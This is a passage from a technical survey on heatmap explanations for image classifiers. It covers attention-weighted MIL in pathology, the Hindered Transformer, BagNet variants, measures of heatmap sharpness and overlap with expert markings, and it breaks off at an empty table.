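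Attention can break independence even when every patch score is local. Let $v_i$ be the class score of patch $i$ and $u_i$ a second number that determines its weight. The image's score is

$$S = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

A map of the products $a_i v_i$ is complete, meaning that its entries add up to the score, but an entry can differ from the effect of removing its patch. Suppose an image has two patches with weights 0.75 and 0.25 and values 4 and 0. The map shows 3 for the first patch and 0 for the second, so the score is 3. Removing the second patch raises the first patch's weight to 1 and the score to 4, so the second patch had lowered the score by a quarter even though its entry is 0.

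In general, removing patch $k$ changes the score by

$$S' - S = \frac{a_k}{1-a_k}\,(S - v_k)$$

Removing a patch raises the score whenever the patch's value is below the image's score, even if that value is positive. If the second patch had a value of 2 instead of 0, the map would show it contributing +0.5 to a score of 3.5, but removing it would still raise the score to 4.

Deleting a patch from a plain average changes the score in a similar way, because the divisor shrinks. A fair comparison therefore replaces a patch, which keeps the number of patches fixed. Replacing a patch with another of the same value leaves a plain average unchanged, but it can change the score under attention. Replacing the second patch with one that also has the value 0 but receives almost no weight raises the score from 3 to nearly 4.

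### Heatmaps on pathology slides

Attention heatmaps are common in pathology. A network turns each patch of a slide into a vector, and a second network learns from the slide's label alone how to combine the vectors. *No negatives needed* (2025) distinguishes instance-based models, which score every patch independently and then combine the scores, from embedding-based models, which combine the vectors. It uses an instance-based model because the patch scores can be mapped directly. According to *Few-Shot Learning from Gigapixel Images via Hierarchical Vision-Language Alignment and Modeling* (Wong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), embedding-based models are generally more effective, and many of them weight the vectors by attention.

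The usual heatmap for these models is incomplete because it shows only the weights $a_i$. If the final classifier is linear, the slide's score is a sum of $a_i v_i$, so a patch with a weight of 0.02 and a value of 50 contributes twice as much as one with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1. The first patch is still almost invisible on this heatmap.

*ReaMIL* (2026) adds that the heavily weighted patches are not guaranteed to be enough to reach the same prediction, and that the remaining patches may still carry evidence. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) and *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) also say that attention maps do not faithfully represent how the models decide.

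Javed, Juyal and colleagues, in *Additive MIL*, restored completeness by moving the classifier inside the sum. As *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) describes the design, the model multiplies each patch vector $h_i$ by its attention weight and passes the result through a patch classifier $\psi$:

$$S = \sum_i \psi(a_i h_i)$$

According to Javed and colleagues, this keeps predictive performance similar and makes each patch's contribution exactly computable. The contributions do add up to the score, but a patch's weight still depends on all the other patches, so its contribution does not predict how the score would change if the patch were removed.

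A BagNet avoids the problem. *Deep Learning Under the Microscope* (Paschali, Naeem and colleagues) adapted one with a 9-pixel receptive field to pathology images. The model averages the vectors of all patches in a group and applies one linear classifier, so the group's score is a plain mean of local scores. On images of colorectal tissue, it classified 98.0% of the groups correctly, compared with 91.8% and 88.0% for two versions of an attention-based model. On lymph node slides, it scored 86.9%, compared with 82.8% for the attention-based model.

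The BagNet had an advantage in this comparison because it started from ImageNet weights and the attention-based models did not. The colorectal collection is also small, with only 100 images, 20 of them in each test set. The results are therefore weak evidence against the general advantage of embedding-based models, but they do show that a strictly local model can work on tissue where small groups of cells determine the label.

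Other researchers accept that patches interact and look for explanations that reflect this. In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) list context sensitivity among the properties a good explanation needs, along with a distinction between positive and negative evidence. Context sensitivity is close to the opposite of independence. If a model treats immune cells differently when a tumour is nearby, a map of fixed contributions would misdescribe the model. In Hense and colleagues' own tests of faithfulness, their method consistently scored better than earlier explanation methods, most clearly when predicting biomarkers. How well such heatmaps work in general remains unsettled. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) write that the heatmaps' validity has barely been investigated, although people use them widely to check models and look for new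 biomarkers.

### The Hindered Transformer

A vision transformer mixes patches much more thoroughly than an attention-weighted sum does. It turns each patch into a vector called a token, adds information about the patch's position, and places the class token in front. In every layer, self-attention first adds a weighted mixture of all tokens to each token, and a small network then processes each token separately. After a few layers, a patch token may contain information from anywhere in the image.

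Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, removed most of this mixing. In their Hindered Transformer, or HiT, patch tokens never exchange information through attention. If $x_l[0]$ is the class token in layer $l$ and $x_l[1{:}]$ are the patch tokens, the layer computes

$$x_{l+1}[0] = x_l[0] + \mathrm{MHA}\big(x_l[0],\,x_l[1{:}]\big)$$

$$x_{l+1}[1{:}] = x_l[1{:}] + \mathrm{MLP}\big(x_l[1{:}]\big)$$

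MHA is multi-head attention, which runs several sets of attention weights in parallel, and MLP is the multilayer perceptron, the small network. The class token receives information from the patches but sends none back. It also skips the MLP, because a non-linear step would mix the patches' contributions so that they could no longer be separated.

These restrictions make the class token a sum. In one layer, a single attention head adds $a_p(x_pW_V + b_V)$ for every patch $p$, where $x_p$ is the patch's token, $a_p$ its weight, and $W_V$ and $b_V$ are learned. Combining the heads is a linear operation, so one can still split the result by patch. If $t_{l,p}$ is what patch $p$ adds in layer $l$, the final class token is

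$$x_L[0] = x_0[0] + \sum_{l}\Big(b^l + \sum_p t_{l,p}\Big)$$

The starting value $x_0[0]$ and the constants $b^l$ don't belong to any patch, so Jeanneret and colleagues divide them equally among all patches. They then apply the linear classifier to each patch's total, as in class activation mapping, and the values in the resulting map add up to the logit. Summing over patches instead of layers gives each layer's contribution, and the last layers contribute most.

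HiT's map is therefore complete, and each token contains only local information. The attention weights, however, depend on each other and on the whole image, because they come from a softmax over all patches and depend on the class token, which contains information from the whole image by the second layer. Covering one patch can therefore change what every other patch contributes, as in the example with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

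The restrictions reduce accuracy considerably. DeiT3-B, in the table, is an ordinary vision transformer of similar size whose training recipe HiT follows closely. The figures are the percentages of images for which the model's top prediction was correct.

| Model | ImageNet | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-B | 83.6 | 84.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| HiT-B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| HiT-B without token pooling | 71.5 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 84.7 |

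Part of the gap may be due to too little training. Training a smaller HiT for 600 passes through ImageNet instead of 300 raised its accuracy from 69.3% to 71.4%, and Jeanneret and colleagues suspect that the network had not finished learning.

Token pooling recovers 3.5 points of HiT's ImageNet accuracy by letting each token cover a larger area. HiT starts from patches 8 pixels wide and twice averages each 2 by 2 block of tokens into one, so a 224-pixel image goes from 784 tokens to 196 and then 49. In the last four layers, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 16 of the original patches. To draw the map, Jeanneret and colleagues divide each pooled token's contribution equally among its patches. If a bird's eye in one patch supplies all the evidence, each of the 16 patches still receives a sixteenth of it. Since the last layers contribute most, much of the map is only precise to 32 pixels.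 Without pooling, the maps are finer and do better in tests that insert or delete parts of the image.

A little communication between patches can raise accuracy substantially. In an 18-layer version of HiT, Jeanneret and colleagues replaced average pooling with a 3 by 3 convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens with learned weights. Accuracy after 300 passes rose from 65.6% to 75.9%. They kept average pooling in the main model because the convolution entangles information from different patches.

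### Self-attention on top of BagNet

The retinal hybrid by Djoumessi and colleagues mixes patches later, after BagNet has turned them into vectors. The model makes a half-resolution copy of BagNet's grid, applies self-attention within square windows of both grids, enlarges the coarse result and adds it to the fine one. More convolutions and the classifier follow. The added layers raise the parameter count from 16 million to 63 million.

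The evidence map still adds up to the decision, as in a plain BagNet, but each value is no longer guaranteed to depend only on a 33-pixel patch. BagNet's cells lie 8 pixels apart and the windows are 10 cells wide, so with the fine grid alone a value can depend on a region 9 × 8 + 33 = 105 pixels wide. If the coarse grid uses windows of the same size, each covers 20 of the original cells and the region grows to 185 pixels, more than a third of the photograph's width. A small bleed could therefore raise the evidence at a healthy spot some distance away.

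Djoumessi and colleagues describe each value as the local contribution of an input region, and they evaluate the map in squares of 33 pixels to match BagNet's receptive field. The squares match the patches that enter the attention layer, but after that layer a value can depend on pixels outside its square. The network may still keep most evidence near its source, and the sparse hybrid did well on retinopathy when they removed the highlighted regions. But that experiment tested one trained network, whereas a plain BagNet's architecture guarantees, even before training, that each value depends only on its own patch.

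### Built-in or post hoc

The case for building explanations into a model starts from distrust of methods that explain its decisions afterwards. Following an argument by Cynthia Rudin, Wienholt and colleagues warn that an attractive Grad-CAM map can give doctors a false sense of understanding, since few of them know enough about gradients to interpret it correctly. Djoumessi and Berens add that gradients can be close to zero even for features that matter, and that methods that alter the image to measure the effect need many passes through the network.

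The term "built-in" covers very different methods, though. A Soft-CAM version of ResNet-50 has the same map that CAM would compute after training. Böhle and colleagues obtain their explanations by a backward pass, as many post hoc methods do. Post hoc explanations can also be complete, meaning that their values add up to the logit. Jeanneret and colleagues note that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network, has this property. In tests on retinal photographs, two post hoc methods were better than Soft-CAM at identifying the regions that affected the prediction.

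Locality and independence are properties of the network, so no procedure can add them to a finished model that combines distant regions. Anyone who wants them has to restrict the classifier, and the loss in performance depends on the task. On chest X-rays, MedicalPatchNet lost at most 0.009 of AUROC on average, though much more on pneumonia. On ImageNet, HiT lost 8.6 percentage points.

Results on the bird photographs suggest that the lower accuracy comes from locality rather than from providing an explanation. ProtoPFormer, a transformer that compares its tokens with prototypes, reached 84.9% accuracy on them, against 83.0% for the small version of an ordinary transformer and 76.1% for the small HiT. ProtoPFormer lets its tokens mix, so a token that matches a prototype may not represent the patch at its position. The comparison is rough because ProtoPFormer's figure comes from its own paper.

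Post hoc methods are also needed when a hospital already runs a whole-image classifier and wants to know what it relies on. A newly trained patch model would be a different classifier, so it would not explain the one in use. In pathology, for example, *SI-MIL* (2023) trains an ordinary slide model together with an interpretable one, and the ordinary model ends up with a different attention map than if it had been trained alone.

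Critics can also object that patch models only shrink the unexplained part, since a 64-pixel tile still passes through all of EfficientNetV2-S. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in HiT, whose maps show where the evidence lies but not which features affected the decision. Some earlier work on COVID-19 X-rays applied Grad-CAM within each patch. This brings back Grad-CAM's weaknesses but limits their effect, because an error inside a patch cannot move the evidence to another part of the lung.

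Two pathology models describe the content of patches in terms that people can check. The interpretable half of *SI-MIL* uses a linear formula to make predictions from measurable geometric and physical properties of the tissue. Sun and colleagues find recurring visual concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each patch vector as a combination of a few active units. They also let people intervene in the model, and they report accuracy comparable to that of the best slide models.

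Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symb-xMIL* that a heatmap also doesn't show how a model combines evidence from different places. Their post hoc method measures how closely a slide model's behaviour matches human-readable rules. For BagNet and MedicalPatchNet, the rule is known in advance because they only add up the evidence from each patch.

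## How the sharpness of a heatmap is measured

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe PatchNet's heatmaps as sharper than those of CAM and Grad-CAM, based on side-by-side pictures. For the fibrocystic and normal cell nuclei, they show two randomly sampled nuclei from each class and call the PatchNet maps "significantly sharper", without a significance test. For the skin lesions, they show six images and call the PatchNet maps more focused. They give no number for sharpness in the paper or its appendices. Their heatmap measurements are of overlap with regions marked by experts or by a stain.

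A "sharp" heatmap can be one that concentrates its evidence in a small part of the image, has clear edges where the values change abruptly, or resolves small details, so that two neighbouring spots appear as two. A map can have one of these properties without the others. For example, MedicalPatchNet's basic map of 64 uniform squares has clear edges but shows no detail smaller than a square.

### Concentration

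Measures of concentration usually turn the map into shares first. If $m_i$ is the value of cell $i$ and the map has $d$ cells, each cell's share is

$$p_i = \frac{|m_i|}{\sum_j |m_j|}$$

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define the complexity of an explanation as the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

They use the natural logarithm; base 2 gives the result in bits. In bits, entropy ranges from zero, when one cell has all the evidence, to $\log_2 d$, when all $d$ cells have equal evidence. They want low complexity because people cannot process much information at once. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of such definitions, describes entropy as convenient to compute but questions whether it always matches what people mean by complexity.

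The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, is the other common choice. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the absolute values of a map. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest,

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{(k)}\,\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

The Gini value is 0 when all cells have equal shares. Chalasani and colleagues state that it is 1 when only one cell is non-zero, but the formula gives $1-1/d$ for $d$ cells, which is 0.94 for 16 cells and practically 1 for a whole image. They also offer a second definition, 0.5 minus the area under a curve of cumulative shares, which gives half the value of the formula. Gini values from two papers are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same definition.

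A simpler measure is the share of the map above a threshold $\tau$:

$$A_\tau = \frac{1}{d}\,\#\{i : p_i \geq \tau\}$$

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses this measure for text, with a threshold of 0.1 on the absolute scores of the words or word pieces. Lower values are better there, except zero, which only means that every score was small. The same problem occurs with images. In a map of 16 equal cells, each cell's share is 0.0625, so a threshold of 0.1 gives an area of zero for the most diffuse map possible. Setting the threshold at half the map's maximum avoids this.

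*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a paper on object detectors, measures a heatmap's sparsity as its maximum value divided by its mean. A single pixel can change this ratio greatly. In a uniform map of 50,176 pixels, making one pixel ten times as bright raises the ratio from 1 to almost 10 but hardly changes the entropy.

### Arrangement and edges

None of these measures depends on where the cells are. Moving the cells of a map around leaves the entropy, the Gini index, the area and the maximum as they were. Total variation does depend on position, because it adds up the differences between neighbours:

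$$TV = \sum_{r,c} |p_{r+1,c}-p_{r,c}| + |p_{r,c+1}-p_{r,c}|$$

Here $r$ and $c$ are the row and column, and the sum covers only pairs of cells inside the map. The Gini index is a close relative. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) writes it as a sum over all pairs of cells, which for shares that add up to one is

$$G = \frac{1}{2d}\sum_i\sum_j |p_i - p_j|$$

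The Gini index compares every cell with every other, and total variation compares only neighbours. On a map of 4 by 4 cells, the measures give these values:

| Map | Entropy (bits) | Gini index | Cells at half the maximum or more | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 cells equal | 4 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Blurred hill | 3.84 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.67 |
| Four cells, central block | 2 | 0.75 | 25% | 2 |
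| Four cells, rows and columns 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 25% | 3 |
| Four cells, one in each corner | 2 | 0.75 | 25% | 2 |
| One cell away from the border | 0 | 0.94 | 6% | 4 |

The blurred hill has shares of 4/36 in each of the four central cells, 1/36 in each corner and 2/36 in each remaining cell. In the maps with four nonzero cells, each of those cells has a share of 1/4. Only total variation distinguishes the central block from the scattered cells at rows and columns 1 and 3. The block has eight outer edges, each with a difference of 1/4, so its total variation is 2. The scattered cells have twelve such edges, so their total variation is 3.

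But total variation is also 2 for the four corner cells, although they are as far apart as the map allows, because cells at the border have fewer neighbours and so add fewer differences. Moving the block into a corner lowers its total variation from 2 to 1 without changing its shape. Total variation therefore depends on both fragmentation and closeness to the border. Adding a ring of zeros around the map before computing total variation would remove the effect of the border.

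Total variation is also a poor measure of how abrupt an edge is. The differences between neighbouring values add up to 1 both in a row with an abrupt edge (0, 0, 1, 1) and in a row with a gradual one (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Squaring the differences before adding them gives 1 for the abrupt edge and 1/3 for the gradual one. It is unclear whether a high total variation is good, because a map with crisp outlines and a map full of speckle both have more of it than a blurred map. The work on attribution priors uses total variation as a penalty during training, to discourage differences between neighbouring pixels.

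### Compressed file size

Compression programs store predictable images in fewer bytes, so the size of the compressed heatmap can serve as a measure of how noisy it is. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed file size and image entropy as auxiliary criteria, because a good heatmap should highlight the relevant parts and nothing more. They compared sensitivity maps (the size of the gradient at each pixel), deconvolution (which runs the network's operations backwards) and layer-wise relevance propagation, on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Average file sizes in kilobytes were:

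| Images and format | Sensitivity | Deconvolution | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes), PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ImageNet (objects), PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places (scenes), PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| SUN397, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ImageNet, JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

Relevance propagation also did best in the paper's main test, which measured how fast the class score fell as the highlighted regions were replaced. This agreement supports using file size as a rough indicator of noise. However, the difference in size depends on the file format. Relevance propagation's maps are 13 to 16% smaller than the sensitivity maps as PNG files and over 40% smaller as JPEG files.

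File size seems to be a poor measure of how widely the evidence is spread. Samek and colleagues write that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, whereas the background matters less for object categories. If so, accurate maps of scenes should be more diffuse than those of objects, but the file sizes of the relevance maps for scenes and objects differ by at most one kilobyte.

Samek and colleagues report a different entropy from the entropy of shares. They used MATLAB's entropy function, which depends on how often each grey level occurs in the image, regardless of how bright the levels are. On the 4 by 4 maps, it gives 0 bits when all cells are equal, because there is only one grey level, and 0.81 bits for the central block. The entropy of shares ranks the maps in the opposite order, with 4 bits for equal cells and 2 bits for the central block. If a paper reports "entropy" without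 a formula, it could be either measure.

Even maps also score well if a smaller file counts as sharper. A uniform tint compresses to almost nothing, and blurring a map usually makes its file smaller. CAM's smooth maps would probably score better than PatchNet's on this measure, although people who look at the maps call PatchNet's sharper. *SketchXplain* (2026), which explains classifiers with sketches, found no reliable way to compare visual complexity across different kinds of picture, so it uses two proxies, the size of a JPEG XL file and the average entropy of blocks 11 pixels wide. It notes that block entropy does not capture how the pixels within a block are arranged.

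### The smallest detail a map can resolve

Engineers test a camera lens by photographing a point of light and measuring how wide the spot is in the picture. A similar test for heatmaps plants a small object in an image and compares the map $M$ before and after:

$$D(x) = M_{\text{with}}(x) - M_{\text{without}}(x)$$

The response width is the number of pixels along a line through the peak where $D$ is at least half its maximum. The object must raise the class score, because otherwise there is no response to measure.

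In a patch model, the patch size limits this width. With patches $q$ pixels wide, an object $w$ pixels wide produces a response at most $q + w - 1$ pixels wide. In a whole-image network, only the receptive field limits the width. Even if only one cell of a 7 by 7 grid responds, the peak in the enlarged map is 32 pixels wide at half height, however small the object is.

The white-square experiment was nearly such a test, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported only the scores of all-black and all-white patches, not how the map changes in between. With 17-pixel patches, a patch contains both colours at 16 positions across each edge of the square. If the score rises steadily over these positions, the map has a soft edge in the right place. If the network gives every mixed patch the score of a white one, which is the optimum for their loss, the map's edge is perfectly abrupt but lies 8 pixels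 outside the square.

A variant of the test places two objects in an image and moves them apart until the map shows two peaks. The smallest distance that produces two peaks is the map's resolution for that type of object. This takes more images, but the result is harder to manipulate.

### Sharper without a new model

Most of these numbers improve if one simply edits the map. Take four cells with the shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

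| Treatment | Shares | Entropy (bits) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| Square the values | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 1.56 | 0.42 |
| Subtract the smallest value | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0 | 1.46 | 0.42 |

In both cases the shares again add up to one, apart from rounding, and the model has not changed. The smallest value can be subtracted without anyone intending it, because many programs do this by default when they stretch the colours. Two groups could therefore report different entropies for identical maps if one measured before stretching and the other after.

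Squaring also narrows the response to a planted object, shrinking the 32-pixel hill above to about 19 pixels at half height. But it can't split one peak into two, because it keeps the order of positive values. The test with two objects is therefore more robust.

Faithfulness tests may not detect this kind of editing. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) use three such tests, which insert or remove pixels in order of their value, and point out that all three depend only on the ranking of the pixels. Squaring a map whose values are all positive would therefore not change its results.

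Their own method has an explicit control for concentration. It follows a path from a black image to the real one and, at each step, distributes the change in the model's output among the pixels. Pixel $i$ with gradient $g_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that the user sets. With two pixels whose squared gradients are 3 and 0, the larger weight is 0.52 at $\tau = 30$, 0.73 at $\tau = 3$ and above 0.999 at $\tau = 0.3$. The same gradients can thus produce an almost even map or a single bright pixel. Myana and colleagues do not simply choose the most concentrated setting. They tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that 3 worked well for several networks, but their theory gives no optimal value.

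Bhatt and colleagues also give procedures for lowering complexity. One takes several maps of the same decision and moves each towards their average, one cell at a time, keeping only the changes that lower the entropy. The aim is to combine what the maps have in common into a readable map. But the procedure makes these changes without using the model, so the lower entropy is no evidence that the new map describes the decision better.

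A sharper map can also reflect a change in the model itself. Chalasani and colleagues trained networks on images altered to mislead them (adversarial training), then computed maps with Integrated Gradients. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the average Gini index rose by 0.081 and accuracy fell by 0.57 percentage points. Penalising the size of the network's weights raised the index by 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 points. For networks with one layer, they prove that adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of features that are only weakly related to the label. The map is then sharper because the model relies on fewer features. The sparsity penalty on the retinal BagNet also changed the model, and was accompanied by missed cases of severe disease.

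### Signed scores and the choice of zero

Patch logits can be negative, so they have to be made non-negative before they are converted to shares. Taking absolute values counts evidence against the class as part of the map's spread, while keeping only the positive part ignores it. Suppose MedicalPatchNet is used to detect a rare finding, and 63 of its 64 tiles have a logit of −3.9, which may only reflect that the finding is rare. The last tile has a logit of +4. With absolute values, all the shares are nearly equal and the entropy is practically 6 bits, the maximum for 64 tiles. With positive parts, the last tile has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0, the minimum.

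Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Comparing its entropy with that of a patch map's absolute values would therefore give Grad-CAM an advantage unrelated to the evidence. One solution is to compute the measures separately for the positive and negative parts of each map and exclude Grad-CAM from the negative comparison.

PatchNet's probabilities are never negative, but the lowest value in a heatmap is above zero. In the ideal solution for the white square, the square fills a quarter of the image and scores 1, while the black remainder scores 1/3. Half of the total score therefore lies outside the square, and the Gini index is 0.25. Subtracting 1/3 from every score raises the index to 0.75.

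For BagNet, the sharpness of a single class map has little meaning, because adding the same number to every class's logit at a patch changes the map but not the prediction. In the earlier example with two patches, such shifts change the cat map from 3 and 1 to 0 and 4, so its entropy falls from 0.81 bits to 0. Measuring the difference between two class maps avoids this problem because the shifts cancel.

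### Maps on different grids

A CAM map may have 49 cells and a PatchNet map 16,384, so their largest possible entropies are 5.6 and 14 bits. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, normalises the entropy so that explanations with different numbers of features are comparable. The usual way to do this is to divide by $\log_2 d$. That keeps the result between 0 and 1, but it does not make it independent of the grid. If each cell of the 4 by 4 map with the central block becomes four smaller cells of equal value, the picture stays the same and the numbers change:

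| Measure | 4 by 4 cells | 8 by 8 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy $H$ | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| $H/\log_2 d$ | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| $\log_2 d - H$ | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Gini index | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total variation | 2 | 1 |

Subtracting the entropy from its maximum, instead of dividing it by the maximum, gives a measure that does not depend on how many cells the same heatmap is divided into. The Gini index also has this property. Interpolating between cells still changes both measures, because it adds intermediate values and so changes the heatmap itself.

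Averaging the finer map down to the coarser grid makes the two maps comparable, but it hides any extra detail in the finer map. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) computes entropy and the Gini index at several spatial scales. It compares attribution maps from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to maps from versions of CLIP trained to resist misleading changes to the image. The two kinds of map differed consistently at coarse scales, whether each coarse cell was the maximum or the average of the finer cells it covered.

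Measuring at several scales can also show how the bright cells are arranged. Averaging the 4 by 4 map down to 2 by 2 cells turns a block in the corner into a single bright cell, and turns the cells at rows and columns 1 and 3 into an even map. But the central block also becomes an even map, because it has one cell in each quarter. Shifting the coarse grid by one row and one column of the original map and averaging again would reveal the block.

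### A sharp map can be wrong

Entropy, the Gini index, area, total variation and file size are computed from the map alone, so they cannot measure whether the map is faithful to the model. For example, there are 1,820 ways to highlight four of 16 cells equally, and all of the resulting maps have the same entropy and Gini index. If the model's decision depends on one particular set of four cells, the other 1,819 maps are wrong but equally concentrated.

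Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. A map that highlights the whole digit has clear outlines and leaves the background dark, but it does not show why the classifier chose 3 instead of 8 or 9. Part of the evidence is in the empty background on the left, where a stroke is missing.

PatchNet's maps of mouse cells show white lines where the nucleus meets a black background, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues created by filling the area around each nucleus with zeros. They take the lines as a sign that the network learned high contrast as a feature of mouse nuclei. The lines may well reflect what the network used, but part of the contrast at the edge comes from the zero filling, and a crisp line makes that contrast look like a property of the cell.

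The opposite error is to reject a truthful map because it is diffuse. A classifier that recognises bark by its texture finds evidence in nearly every patch, and its map should show that. Bhatt and colleagues say that an explanation with equal values everywhere counts as complex even if it is faithful. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) tested ten measures on five explanation methods and three datasets of satellite and aerial images, where a class such as farmland can fill most of the picture. They concluded that complexity measures are unreliable for classes that cover a large area. Measures of how stable a map is under small changes to the image were more reliable.

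Averaging several maps can make the result more accurate but less sharp. In an example by Bhatt and colleagues, one explanation gives two features the values −1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each has an entropy of zero, but their average, −0.5 and 0.5, has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two features. Bhatt and colleagues also show that the error of an average is never larger than the average error of the explanations being averaged. If the true values were −0.5 and 0.5, only the average would be correct, even though it has the highest entropy of the three.

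Sharpness is useful for choosing between two maps of the same decision, but only after they have done equally well in tests of faithfulness. The map with less clutter is easier to read, and noise unrelated to the model raises entropy and file size.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparisons have to use the same images and the same class, because the image affects the result. Chalasani and colleagues found that ordinary networks already had quite a high Gini index on handwritten digits, where most pixels are black. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from a baseline image, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets a score of zero. They therefore reported the change in the index between two models on the same images instead of its absolute value.

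The maps should also all show logits or all show probabilities, and use the same grid, zero point and rule for negative values. They should not be stretched or thresholded before the measurement. Planted objects should have the same size and contrast and appear at several positions, because an object in the middle of a patch or cell can produce a different response from one on the border.

Holding the network fixed is harder, because PatchNet and the two networks behind the CAM and Grad-CAM maps are different classifiers and may rely on different parts of the image. When their maps differ in sharpness, the cause may be how the maps are drawn or the classifiers themselves. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference in the texture pictures to enlargement, which PatchNet avoids. They could have tested this with PatchNet alone by scoring one patch every 8 pixels, the cell spacing in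 their CAM network, and enlarging the result in the same way. If that map still looked much sharper than CAM's, enlargement would not be the main reason.

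## Comparing heatmaps with expert markings

Many studies judge a heatmap by its localisation accuracy, meaning how well it overlaps regions that experts have marked, such as lesions. The score depends on the model and the expert as well as the method that computes the map. Different measures of overlap can also rank the same maps in opposite orders.

### What each measure rewards

Let $M$ be the set of pixels an expert marked and $H$ the set of pixels where the heatmap exceeds a threshold. Exact match is the share of all pixels on which the two agree, including pixels that both leave out. Recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU) are

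$$\text{recall} = \frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap H|}{|M\cup H|}$$

Pixel-level AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked pixel has a higher heatmap value than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting half. It needs no threshold. The hit rate, also called the pointing game, is the share of images in which the heatmap's brightest pixel lies inside the marked region.

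In an image of 100 pixels, 10 of them marked, four simple maps get these scores:

| Map | Exact match | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 90% | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0.50 |
| Everything highlighted | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| One correct pixel | 91% | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| All 10 marked pixels and 20 others | 80% | 100% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Exact match favours maps that highlight little, because most pixels are unmarked. Precision does too, while recall favours maps that highlight a lot. Highlighting unmarked pixels and missing marked ones both lower IoU. The hit rate depends on only one pixel, so a map with only that pixel correct would count as a full success.

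### PatchNet on skin lesions

The melanoma images came with masks of four kinds of dermoscopic features, which are structures in the skin that indicate melanoma. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared these masks with heatmaps of 150 images. Sixty of the images contain none of the features, so they calculated recall on only the other 90. To calculate exact match and recall, they rounded the heatmap values at a threshold of 0.5.

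| Map | Exact match | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchNet, 21-pixel patches | 76.9% | 68.8% | 0.788 |
| CAM | 62.6% | 62.2% | 0.667 |
| Grad-CAM | 87.3% | 28.5% | 0.725 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM has the best exact match and by far the worst recall because it labeled most of each image as background. A blank map might have had an even higher exact match. It would score 100% on the 60 images without features and fall below Grad-CAM's overall 87.3% only if features covered more than 21% of the other 90 images on average.

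The threshold also affects the comparison. If the features covered 5% of all pixels, then by these figures PatchNet would have highlighted about 23% of the pixels outside the features, CAM 37% and Grad-CAM 10%. PatchNet and Grad-CAM would then both have a precision of about 14%. Much of their difference in recall may therefore come from how much of the image each map highlights at the 0.5 threshold, which is arbitrary for Grad-CAM because its values are not probabilities. PatchNet still leads on AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold.

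The comparison lacks a simple baseline, such as a map that highlights the whole lesion evenly. The features lie within the lesion, so if they cover 5% of the image and the lesion covers 30%, this map has a recall of 100%, an exact match of 75% and an AUROC of 0.87, although it doesn't show which parts of the lesion indicate melanoma. PatchNet's maps show lesion-free skin in black, so its AUROC may largely reflect the difference between lesion and skin. Computing AUROC only over pixels inside the lesion would test whether the maps distinguish the features from the rest of the lesion.

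### PatchNet and a stain for condensed DNA

Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked the heatmaps of cell nuclei against a stain instead of expert markings. The protein CENP-A gathers where DNA is highly condensed, and highly condensed DNA is a sign of fibrocystic cells. They stained 354 normal nuclei for CENP-A and compared the stained pixels with those that each heatmap marked as fibrocystic.

| Map | Exact match | Recall | AUROC |
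|---|---|---|---|
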